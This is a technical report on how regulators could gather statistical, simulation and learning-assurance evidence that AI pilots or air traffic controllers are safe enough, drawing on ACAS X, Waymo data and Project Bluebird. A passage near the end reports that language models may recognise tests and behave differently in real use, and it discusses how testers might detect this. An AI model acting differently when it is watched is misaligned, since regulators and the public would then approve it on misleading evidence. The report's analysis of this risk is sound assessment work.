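All these figures assume that the hours are independent, but aircraft that run the same software and receive the same data can fail together. Suppose that every trigger, such as a corrupted navigation update, always causes five aircraft to fail at once. A trial would then have a fifth as many chances to reveal the problem, so supporting the 10⁻⁹ limit would take 15 billion failure-free hours instead of 3 billion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for a different kind of dependence by giving the system a separate, unknown chance of failing again straight after a failure.

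These calculations also hold only if the system stays the same. Under *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results can support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. If a manufacturer updates its AI pilot once a year, 100 aircraft never log more than 400,000 hours on any version. Even with no failures, those hours rule out only failure rates above 7.5×10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 7,500 times the catastrophic limit. A manufacturer can argue that an update was too small to matter, but it needs evidence other than the flying hours to support that argument.

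A trial flown mostly in easy conditions can miss a high failure rate in hard ones. Suppose an AI flies a million trial hours without a failure, and 1% of those hours are near thunderstorms. Its failure rate seems to be below 3×10⁻⁶ per hour. But only 10,000 of the hours were near storms, so an AI that fails once in 4,000 hours there, and never anywhere else, could still have completed the trial without a failure. If an airline then uses that AI where 5% of flying hours are near storms, it will fail at about four times the upper limit calculated from the trial.

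*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) deals with the same problem for self-driving cars that move from winter to summer conditions. The old miles can still count as evidence, but only if the assessor has good reason to believe the new conditions are no worse.

Poor records are another source of error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard, which is usually much more dangerous. They found that even a calculation meant to be cautious could give dangerously optimistic results with such data.

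### When a frequent event stands in for a rare one

Accidents are so rare that they are hard to measure, but a fall in some more common event does not necessarily mean that accidents will fall too. Developers of self-driving cars have years of data on "disengagements", in which a human driver takes over from the automation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that a falling rate of disengagements does not show that a car is becoming safer. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and some dangerous moments go undetected by both the car and the driver. As the automation improves, drivers also trust it more and pay less attention, so they may miss more of the failures that remain. Judging developers by this rate also rewards them for reducing disengagements, whether or not their cars are safer.

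A downward trend is also weak evidence about the latest update. If the new version is much worse than the last one, the trend won't show it until something goes wrong. All of this would apply to an AI flying with a safety pilot. Once the pilot takes over, nobody sees what the AI would have done. Salako and Muhammad make the same point about automatic braking, where a safe outcome doesn't show that the car needed to brake, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

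Losses of separation have the same weakness as a measure of collision risk. Suppose that under human control, one loss of separation in 10,000 ends in a collision. An AI has half as many losses, but they are stranger and leave less time to recover, and one in 2,000 ends in a collision. The AI would easily pass a comparison based on losses of separation while causing two and a half times as many collisions. Nobody can measure the one-in-2,000 figure without waiting for collisions, which counting losses of separation was supposed to avoid.

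If an AI has more losses of separation than human controllers do, and they are just as serious, a regulator can refuse approval without waiting for a collision. If the AI has fewer, the regulator also needs to know how close the aircraft came and what stopped them from getting closer.

### What evidence from before the trial can add

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that establishing very high reliability requires strong grounds for confidence before testing begins. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. In their example, an observer with no initial opinion who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another 1,000. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to give it even odds of running for another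 billion.

Good evidence from design reviews and laboratory tests should reduce the flying needed. But nobody can justify a complete prior for an AI pilot, and when a trial produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that they can defend, then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result.

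Zhao and colleagues work through an example in which a self-driving car must be at least as safe as human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Before the road trial, the assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The least favourable assumption about the remaining 10% is that the car is slightly worse than a human driver, because such a car would be too dangerous to approve but hard to detect.

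The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Every mile without a fatality raises the odds a little, because a car with the human fatality rate would have been more likely to have one. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, whereas the zero-failure bound would require 275 million. If the assessor starts out only 10% sure that the car is safe enough, the method requires 476 million miles.

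The same calculation applies to an aircraft system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. In the table, the prior belief is that the system's true failure rate is 10⁻¹¹ per hour or lower.

| Confidence before the trial | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 billion | 13,000 |
| 50% | 3 billion | 7,400 |
| 90% | 750 million | 1,900 |
| 94% | 190 million | 490 |
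| 95% | None | 0 |

Test flying is only practical when the assessor is already so close to 95% confident that almost nothing is left to prove. Conservative Bayesian inference is more useful for modest targets. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles, Zhao and colleagues found that strong prior evidence cut the test to under 1,000 miles, while the standard method required two to three times as many.

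The 90% also needs support, which Zhao and colleagues suggest could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, or from the record of similar systems developed in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, with no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2). Eight successes would give 90%. But a success here means a system with a true failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ or lower, and confirming that for even one of the eight would take far more flying than any aircraft type has ever done.

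An accident during the trial greatly increases the amount of testing needed to support the claim. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, with a stricter limit, the method requires 3.9 billion miles after a single fatality, over three times as many as a standard Bayesian calculation does.

The method also lets an assessor count evidence from one software version toward the next. If the old version has completed its 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. For the aircraft system with 90% prior confidence, the same 1% doubt about an update would require about 210 million flight hours, which would take 100 aircraft more than 500 years.

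Developers of self-driving cars have not waited for proof of this kind. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) expect companies to launch before they have enough accident data for high confidence. They argue that this can be responsible if companies combine feasible testing with rigorous engineering and close monitoring after launch. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a version of this approach called "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation on a small scale justifies gradual expansion.

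### Why driverless cars are easier to measure

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has enough data to compare its cars with human drivers directly. According to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Over that distance, Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000. About 3 of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

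These are the company's own figures, and the comparison has weak points. Many human crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo has to estimate the injury crashes missing from the human data. The human figures also leave out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. An independent study also favoured Waymo, though by less, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

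Errors in the human figures would have to be very large to reverse an 82% difference, and chance cannot explain it. Detecting a halving of the crash rate takes enough miles for human drivers to have had 21 crashes. For injury crashes, that is under 6 million miles, and Waymo has driven about 50 times as many. For serious-injury crashes, it is about 100 million miles, which Waymo has also passed. Waymo hasn't driven enough to compare deaths alone, which would take 1.9 billion miles at the 2013 US average. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three fatalities in Waymo's 271 million miles.

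Injury crashes on the road are part of the harm regulators want to prevent, and they are common enough for a developer to measure directly. In airline flying, most of the harm comes from a few catastrophes. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, or every 13,000 hours at 20 miles per hour. The world's airlines have a fatal accident about every 11 million hours, so these accidents are more than 800 times rarer. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers over a distance in which people would be expected to have 1,000 injury crashes. For a comparison based on 1,000 expected fatal accidents, an AI pilot would have to fly every airliner in the world for nearly 150 years.

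## What simulation can and cannot show

Most hours in a flight trial contain no danger, so they provide little evidence of how a system copes with it. A simulator can skip those hours and start each run shortly before two aircraft pass close to each other. In the United States, aircraft have such an encounter about once in 61 flight hours, according to a safety analysis by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2009). At that rate, six million simulated encounters correspond to about 365 million flight hours, which a fleet of 100 aircraft would take about 900 years to fly. But the results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated encounters resemble real ones and occur in the right proportions.

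### From radar tracks to a risk ratio

An encounter model is a statistical model, built from recorded flights, that generates realistic close approaches between aircraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers built the main US models. They collected nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, picked out the encounters and fitted probabilities to variables that describe how the aircraft moved. The models have to link these variables. Aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes, for example, so a model that drew speed and altitude separately would produce airliners cruising at the speed of a light aircraft.

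The links take the form of Bayesian networks, in which the probabilities for one variable depend on the values of others. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) explains that each encounter model has two of these networks. One supplies the aircraft's starting positions and motion, and the other supplies the changes from one moment to the next.

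Engineers run the generated encounters with and without the system they are testing. They count a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, but counting them avoids having to model the shape of each aircraft. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

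For version 7.1 of TCAS II, MIT Lincoln Laboratory found a risk ratio of 1.59% if both crews follow their instructions. The ratio rises sixfold, to 9.61%, if one crew does not respond, and to 12.29% if the other aircraft has no TCAS. SESAR JU's *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* says that pilots' responses often don't exactly match those TCAS is designed for, so the 1.59% figure is too low. One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, which Airbus has already certified equipment to do.

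The choice of encounter model also changes the result. The US model gave lower risk ratios than EUROCONTROL's most recent model at the time, but a higher overall rate of near mid-air collisions. *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) points out that these models leave out where and when the recorded aircraft flew, so they can estimate the average risk for a type of traffic but not the risk in a particular sector at a particular time.

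The models used to simulate close approaches between airliners include the effect of human controllers, whose instructions link the two aircraft's paths. An AI would turn and climb aircraft at different moments, so the remaining close approaches would be different too. Engineers could reuse the existing models to test a new collision-avoidance system in today's airspace, but they would need new ones for airspace that an AI controls. They face a similar problem with air taxis, which have flown too little to provide the data, so engineers have to rely on expert judgement.

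### Making rare failures common

If a system fails in one encounter out of a billion, measuring that rate by plain random sampling takes billions of runs. Importance sampling needs far fewer. Engineers simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic, then give each one less weight when calculating the failure rate to correct for this.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is hard because one aircraft suddenly climbs towards the other. The system fails in 2% of hard encounters and never in ordinary ones, so its true failure rate is 2 in 100,000. The engineers don't know this rate and have time for 100,000 runs. They use importance sampling and make half the runs hard. Hard encounters are then 500 times more common than in reality, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure.

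| | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hard encounters | 100 | 50,000 |
| Failures, on average | 2 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.002 |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 encounters | 2 | 2 |
| Typical error of the estimate | 71% | 3% |

Plain sampling would need about 50 million runs to get the error down to 3%.

Importance sampling works well only if the engineers know which encounters are hard. Suppose the system also fails in one ordinary encounter out of 100,000, for a reason nobody anticipated. The true rate is then 3 in 100,000. Plain sampling would miss the extra problem 37% of the time. Importance sampling would miss it 61% of the time, because it includes only half as many ordinary encounters. When it does, the engineers would report a rate that is a third too low, with an apparent error of 3%. Katz and colleagues describe a partial solution, the cross-entropy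 method, which adjusts the mix of encounters over several rounds instead of relying on the engineers' first guess.

More runs also cannot correct a wrong encounter model. If the model is built with 1 hard encounter in 1,000 and the true rate is 3 in 1,000, the estimate for hard encounters will be a third of what it should be, whether there are a hundred thousand runs or a hundred billion.

### The ACAS X precedent

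Regulators have already accepted a collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, whose safety case relied heavily on simulation. The FAA began to support this family of systems at the start of the 2010s, and one version, ACAS Xa, is meant to replace TCAS II on airliners. TCAS II consists of many if-then rules. As traffic grew, it began to give too many unnecessary alerts, and engineers found it hard to predict how changing one rule would affect the others.

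The designers of ACAS X had a computer work out which order to give pilots in each situation. They gave it a model of how aircraft move and how long pilots take to react, with a large penalty for a collision and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an order. The computer worked backwards from the moment of collision to calculate the expected penalty for each possible order in each situation, and stored the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up its situation and chooses the order with the lowest expected penalty. The designers then spent 15 months alternately testing the system in simulation and adjusting it.

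*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the results that MIT Lincoln Laboratory presented to RTCA, the US standards body for avionics. The SA01 set focuses on a known weakness of TCAS.

| Set of encounters | Number simulated | Near mid-air collisions with TCAS | With ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory model | 5,956,128 | 2.2 per 10,000 | 1.7 per 10,000 | 20% |
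| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.4 per 10,000 | 3.6 per 10,000 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 per 10,000 | 187 per 10,000 | 54% |

In another set of 293,101 encounters, ACAS Xa gave 52% fewer alerts than TCAS. It improved on TCAS in all of these sets, but the size of the safety gain depends on which encounters the testers chose. The 54% figure, for example, describes performance only on a problem that TCAS was known to handle badly.

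In two flight-test campaigns during development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters, far fewer than in the simulations, with enough spacing to keep everyone safe. Even if near mid-air collisions had been possible and none had happened, 279 encounters could rule out only failure rates above about 1%, some 60 times the rate in the Lincoln Laboratory simulations. The team used the flights to check and correct the simulator, find faults and learn what pilots thought of the alerts. Katz and colleagues explain that such flights are not meant to prove that a system is safe enough.

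Airline pilots then flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months. The evaluation showed that the team needed to change the logic for traffic alerts, which warn of nearby aircraft before any order to climb or descend, and adjust the software that tracks other aircraft. Tens of millions of simulated encounters had not prompted these changes.

RTCA accepted ACAS X as a standard in September 2018. SESAR JU's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) describes Europe's own assessment, which tested the new logic in encounter models with simulated pilot responses and examined whether the alerts would fit with air traffic control. ICAO has also adopted ACAS Xa, and EASA's *Introduction of ACAS Xa for operations in the single European sky* proposed changing EU rules to allow it. Checking continues in service. The equipment broadcasts a report every time it issues an order, and analysts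 collect these reports to look for faults.

An AI pilot or controller would need the same kinds of evidence as ACAS Xa, but ACAS Xa solves a much easier problem. It makes one type of decision, usually about two aircraft, in the last minute before a possible collision, and its vertical logic depends on five variables. It is also a backup, so it causes harm only if the controller and crews have already failed or if it gives a bad order. An AI controller would manage many aircraft for hours, and each instruction would change the situations it faced later. Reaching an accepted standard for ACAS Xa still took most of a decade.

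### Searching for failures

Sampling estimates how often a system fails but may produce few examples of the rarest failures. Adaptive stress testing searches for those failures directly. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was developing it.

The method treats the simulator as a game. At each step, a search algorithm chooses what the pilots do next, such as turning or descending faster. It earns a large reward if the aircraft have a near mid-air collision. If they don't, it loses points, and it loses more the farther apart they stay. It also earns more for events that are likely in real traffic, because otherwise it would mostly find cases where pilots suddenly dive at each other. Over thousands of attempts, the algorithm learns which choices bring the aircraft closer, and it returns the most probable route to a failure it has found.

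Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters they searched and in 25 of the 100 three-aircraft encounters. These percentages are not failure rates, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the search algorithm had up to 2,000 attempts to make each two-aircraft encounter go wrong. Random sampling with a later prototype gave a rate of about 1 in 5,700 encounters, a thousand times lower than 18%.

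The individual cases are more useful than the percentages. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to react, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In some three-aircraft cases, the aircraft exchanged messages in pairs, and each received contradictory instructions from the other two. All three then got the same order, which kept them at the same height as they converged. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

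ACAS X was safer overall, but the team also searched for encounters in which it failed and TCAS did not, and found 28 in 27,000 simulated paths. A search of the same size for the opposite case found 39. Some of the 28 arose because ACAS X waits longer to alert, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A regulator could ask for the same comparison between an AI and human controllers, if somebody could build a good enough model of the humans.

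If the search finds nothing, the system may still have a failure that the algorithm missed. (Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible, but only within a simplified model.) The search also covers only what the simulator can vary. Here, the sensors had no noise and every pilot eventually obeyed every order, so the algorithm could not find a failure that began with a bad altitude reading or a crew that ignored the alert.

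### How a simulator earns trust

Testing an AI controller requires a simulator of a whole airspace. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK's main air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin for this purpose. A digital twin is a simulation of a real airspace, fitted to recorded data. This one covers the London area above 19,500 feet and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016.

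Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out what the team would have to show before anyone relied on the twin. Their framework is an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks one general claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The general claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. The argument has four parts, each of which depends on the one before:

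- The stored data match the real world.
- The virtual airspace reproduces the stored data when it replays past traffic.
- The trajectory predictor, which calculates where aircraft will go next, matches the replay.
- AI controllers receive correct information from the twin, and assessors can measure their performance and follow their plans.

This structure helps the team trace an error to its source. For instance, the records sometimes show "descend now" where the controller said "descend when ready". A simulated aircraft would then descend too early, and the team might blame the predictor for a fault in the data. The team uses radar tracks to find when the aircraft began to descend and corrects the label. Other errors come from the virtual airspace, which does not yet support holding patterns and treats an instruction to exceed a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

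The trajectory predictor has to reproduce the variation among real flights as well as the average flight. Two aircraft of the same type descend differently if their weights differ or their pilots fly differently, and the controller usually knows neither the weight nor how the pilot will fly. The digital twin therefore adds corrections, learned from past flights, to a standard physical model, and samples a slightly different set of corrections for each aircraft.

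Keane and colleagues compared simulated descents with real ones by Boeing 737-800s. The simulated and real distributions of the time taken to finish the descent differ by 32 seconds on average. In that time, an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute drops more than the 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum. Where the two distributions differ most, the simulated and real shares of aircraft that have finished descending are about 16 percentage points apart. The team has not set a pass mark, so nobody can say whether this is good enough. So far, the team checks whether the distributions look similar and whether each version improves on the last. The predictor was trained only on data from July to September 2019, so its performance in winter needs a separate check.

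Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin. They limit their claim to accuracy and realism, and expect that operational use would need a separate safety argument with stricter thresholds.

The twin has passed a narrower test, of whether its aircraft fly as they do in the college's own simulator. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes using the twin to give AI controllers an adapted version of the exam that NATS trainees take. Instructors grade the AI controllers, and those grades mean little if the aircraft fly differently in the twin. The team therefore fed the twin the instructions that human trainees had given in past exams and compared the aircraft's paths with the college's records.

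An aircraft passed if it stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 5 flight levels (500 feet) of the record. The instructors had suggested these limits because smaller differences were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict.

| Exam | Trainee runs replayed | Aircraft within both limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
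| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The mean errors are small, and the team checked by hand that the aircraft outside the limits neither created nor removed a conflict. But the limits are wide. Each is half the separation minimum, so two aircraft recorded in the same place could appear 5 nautical miles apart in the twin if each were off by 2.5 miles in opposite directions. The team also excluded aircraft that had received types of instruction the twin does not support.

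More importantly, the check compares one simulator with another, so it shows that the AI takes nearly the same exam as the trainees, but not that either simulator matches real traffic. Even a perfect replay of real traffic would test the twin only on instructions that human controllers gave. An AI may send aircraft along paths that those controllers never use, leaving no record to compare them with.

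### What the simulator leaves out

Designers can simulate only the conditions they think of and have data for. The Bluebird team removes emergency, military and police flights from its data, so the digital twin's recorded traffic gives an AI controller no practice with an aircraft that has lost an engine. The team uses language models to write new traffic scenarios that include rare situations, and it plans to add sudden events such as storms. These scenarios widen the range of tests, but they do not show how often such events happen, so the results cannot be used to calculate an accident rate.

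People's reactions to an AI are even harder to simulate. At Überlingen in Germany in 2002, two aircraft collided after one crew followed the controller's instruction, which contradicted the order from TCAS. A simulation in which crews always obey TCAS could not have produced that accident. Engineers can model how pilots respond to TCAS from decades of records, but no such records exist for an AI controller. Pilots might query its instructions more often than a person's, or trust it too much and stop noticing its mistakes. Carvell and colleagues also fix the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so the AI never has to negotiate with another controller who is busy or refuses.

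The exam for AI controllers also leaves out radio misunderstandings. Instructions reach the aircraft through software, so a simulated pilot can't mishear a flight level or answer a call meant for another aircraft. The team has left communication and human factors out of the assessment for now. An AI that never checked pilots' readbacks would therefore score as well as one that caught every mistake in them.

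If an AI is trained and tested in the same simulator, the tests can also miss the effects of the simulator's own errors. Suppose that aircraft in the simulator climb at 2,000 feet a minute, but real ones manage only 1,800. The AI learns to clear an aircraft to climb 4,000 feet through the level of oncoming traffic, so that it reaches a safe height while the two are still just over 5 nautical miles apart. In the simulator, this works however many times it is tested. A real aircraft would need 13 seconds longer to reach that height, and if the two were closing at 900 knots, they would be less than 2 nautical miles apart by then.

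ACAS X had some protection against this. Its designers calculated the table with a simple model in which other aircraft speed up, slow down or turn at random, then tested it with encounter models built from radar data. Other groups also ran their own evaluations. An AI controller should likewise be tested in a second simulator, with a trajectory predictor that a different team has built from different data. Keane and colleagues assume they can assure the twin separately from the AI, but acknowledge the two together might behave in ways that nobody could predict from testing each alone.

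General-purpose language models may recognise that they are being tested and might behave differently in real use. Their good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from a system that can't tell the difference, such as the ACAS X table, which gives the same answer to the same inputs wherever they come from. Monitoring a language model in service may not make up for this. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), tests before release indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

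A language model proposed as an air traffic controller could easily recognise a traffic simulator. The NATS exam, for example, takes place in a fictional sector called Medway, lasts 30 minutes and contains more conflicts than a normal half-hour. Testers could remove such clues by replaying real traffic with real callsigns and long quiet periods. They could also run the same traffic with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the model's instructions. A difference would be a reason to refuse approval, but finding none would not prove that the model would behave the same way with live traffic, since it might have recognised both versions as tests.

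## Checking the AI component itself

Flight trials and simulators test an AI by putting it in various situations and recording what happens, but they cannot cover every situation. Regulators face the same problem with ordinary avionics software, so they also examine how engineers built it. Much of that examination does not work for a trained AI, and regulators are still deciding what should replace it.

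### How ordinary avionics software gets approved

To build a conventional conflict detector, a kind of alerting software that controllers already use, engineers start from a requirement such as "warn at least two minutes before a predicted loss of separation". They break it into detailed requirements, such as how to calculate when the horizontal distance between two aircraft will fall below 5 nautical miles, and write code for each. They then run tests based on the requirements.

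An auditor can follow this chain from every requirement to its code and test, and from every piece of code back to a requirement. If the tests never run part of the code, either a test is missing or the code does something no requirement calls for. The current software standard, DO-178C, requires more thorough tests when a failure could do more harm.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
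|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, showing that it can change the decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | The main requirements, with no check of code coverage |
| E | None | Nothing |

Suppose engineers replace the calculation with a small neural network. It takes the positions, speeds and altitudes of two aircraft, combines them in several layers using 13,000 adjustable numbers called weights, and warns the controller if the result exceeds a threshold. Engineers might prefer a network because it can learn from past flights how aircraft actually climb and turn, which a straight-line projection doesn't account for. EASA's 2024 concept paper includes a similar worked example, a model that predicts climb and descent rates.

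A training algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights until the outputs match recorded examples. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, so the auditor can't trace the weights back to requirements. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

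Each test of a neural network also covers less than a test of ordinary code. If a line of code compares a distance with 5 nautical miles, tests at 4.9 and 5.1 check that line fairly well. A network has no such line, and nobody can list in advance where its answers change, so it could be right at both distances and wrong at 4.93. This can happen even though a trained network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same input.

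### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, evidence about a component's data, training and testing. The applicant has to show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs well enough on inputs outside its training data. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for data and training, making a W, and developed the idea further in *CoDANN II* (2021).

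The applicant begins by declaring the operational design domain. For the conflict detector, this might be airspace above 19,500 feet, aircraft flying at 250 to 600 knots, and radar positions no more than 12 seconds old. It might exclude emergencies and military formations. According to mefby, EASA calls the declared conditions a "proxy" for traceability. An auditor who can't link a warning to a rule can at least check that the warning arose under those conditions.

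Deciding how finely to describe those conditions takes judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a procedure for describing them and tries it on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. The resulting description was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use, but it could still leave something out. If nobody thinks of satellite-navigation jamming, the training data need not include it, and the detector may treat a false position as a real one.

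The applicant then has to show that the data cover the domain and that the labels are correct. Correct labels are especially hard to get for a conflict detector, because each label records whether two aircraft would have lost separation, and controllers turned nearly all such aircraft before that could happen. Engineers therefore have to use a trajectory predictor to calculate what would have happened if the controller had not intervened. Any errors in the predictor then affect both the training and test labels, which is the same problem as training and testing an AI in one simulator.

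The applicant then trains the network and records the data, settings and tools behind each version, so that investigators can later trace a fault. Under EASA's approach, training happens on the ground, and the weights stay fixed once the detector is in service. An applicant who wants credit for the training software has to qualify it, but EASA prefers to rely on checks of the finished network.

Those checks use data not used in training. They have to show generalisation, meaning that the detector works on new traffic from its domain, and robustness, meaning that small disturbances don't change its answer much. A radar error of a tenth of a nautical mile should not stop the detector from warning about two aircraft heading straight for each other.

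The applicant then has to move the network from the training computers to the smaller computer that will run it in service. This often means storing the weights less precisely. If the detector warns at scores above 0.5, a pair of aircraft that scored 0.503 before the move and 0.497 after it would no longer trigger a warning. The applicant therefore has to show that the conversion did not degrade the network. If the processor changes later, the applicant has to analyze again which checks to repeat.

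Once the detector is in service, its operator has to watch for changes that make the training data outdated, such as a new route structure or an aircraft type that climbs unusually steeply. The operator also has to record enough data for accident investigators. EASA wants two kinds of explanation, a technical one for engineers and investigators and a simpler one for the user. A controller might only need to see which two aircraft the warning concerns and where they are likely to meet.

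### How much data is enough

Coverage and generalisation are the hardest of these to measure, so EASA managed a research project on them called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the final report, says the researchers reviewed existing methods, evaluated complex aviation uses and assessed some methods and tools. They also turned the W into a general development pipeline. Applicants can choose from these methods, but EASA still expects them to define and defend suitable performance measures for their own component.

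A universal pass mark would be hard to set because traffic bunches along routes. Suppose six variables describe an encounter between two aircraft, and engineers divide each into ten bands, making a million combinations. Ten million examples would average ten per combination. But if 99% of the examples fall into 1% of the combinations, only 100,000 examples are left for the other 990,000 combinations, so at least 890,000 have none.

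Engineers can relax the requirement so that the data need only cover every pair of bands. Six variables form 15 pairs, which leaves 1,500 combinations that are easy to fill. However, the detector might fail only when a heavy aircraft, a strong tailwind and a late turn coincide. Data that cover every pair of these conditions may contain no example of all three.

For generalisation, EASA asks applicants for quantified bounds on how much worse the component could do on new data. One classical bound applies to a network that gets all n of its training examples right. If its weights could take N different combinations of values, its error rate on new examples from the same source is, with 95% confidence, at most (ln N + 3)/n. The detector's 13,000 weights, stored in 32 bits each, allow 2^416,000 combinations, so ln N is about 288,000. Guaranteeing an error rate below one in 1,000 would therefore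 take about 288 million training examples. More refined bounds exist, but under this one a guarantee from training data alone quickly becomes impractical.

A separate test set does much better. If the detector gets all 3,000 new examples right, its error rate is below one in 1,000 with the same confidence. But this works only if the test set had no influence on the design. If engineers train 1,000 versions and pick one that passes, they need about 9,900 examples. If they look at the failures, retrain and test again on the same data, this calculation no longer applies. The examples also have to be independent, so a hundred radar snapshots of the same two aircraft count for little more than one.

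Even a properly kept test set has the same sample-size problem as flight testing. To show that the detector misses fewer than one conflict in a million, engineers would need to test it on three million independent conflicts without a miss. Learning assurance can find bad data, faulty labels and conversion errors that testing might overlook, but it does not produce a failure rate that can be compared with 10⁻⁹.

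### The rules in December 2026

Four documents matter most, and none of them yet gives an applicant a finished route to approval for a safety-critical AI.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | Data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026; comments closed in August | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
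| FAA's AI safety roadmap | First version published in 2024 | Principles, starting with low-risk uses |
| SAE/EUROCAE standard ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Networks with fixed weights, up to software level C |

NPA 2025-07 is the closest to becoming law. It proposes general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA still had to respond to the comments.

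The concept paper is not binding, but EASA already uses its earlier issues to set conditions for individual applicants. EASA has now added reinforcement learning to the paper. In this method, an AI learns by trial and error in a simulator instead of from labelled examples. An AI controller might well learn this way, and its training data would then be the situations that the simulator and its own choices produced. It is harder to show that these situations cover the domain than to show the same for a fixed set of recordings.

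For Level 3, mefby's summary describes two substitutes for constant human monitoring: remote oversight, in which a person responds to alerts, and delegated oversight by an independent system. EASA intends both to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight, but both work only if problems are detected automatically.

The summary also explains how the credit for a net safety benefit would work. Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a component fails, with no credit for the accidents it prevents. Suppose controllers now miss 100 conflicts a year. The new detector helps them catch 60 of these, but its false warnings distract them and they miss 5 others, so the total falls to 45. Under the proposal, a benefit like this could lower the detector's required assurance level by one step. EASA would not allow this reduction for the most catastrophic failures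 or below a set minimum, and a board would judge each case.

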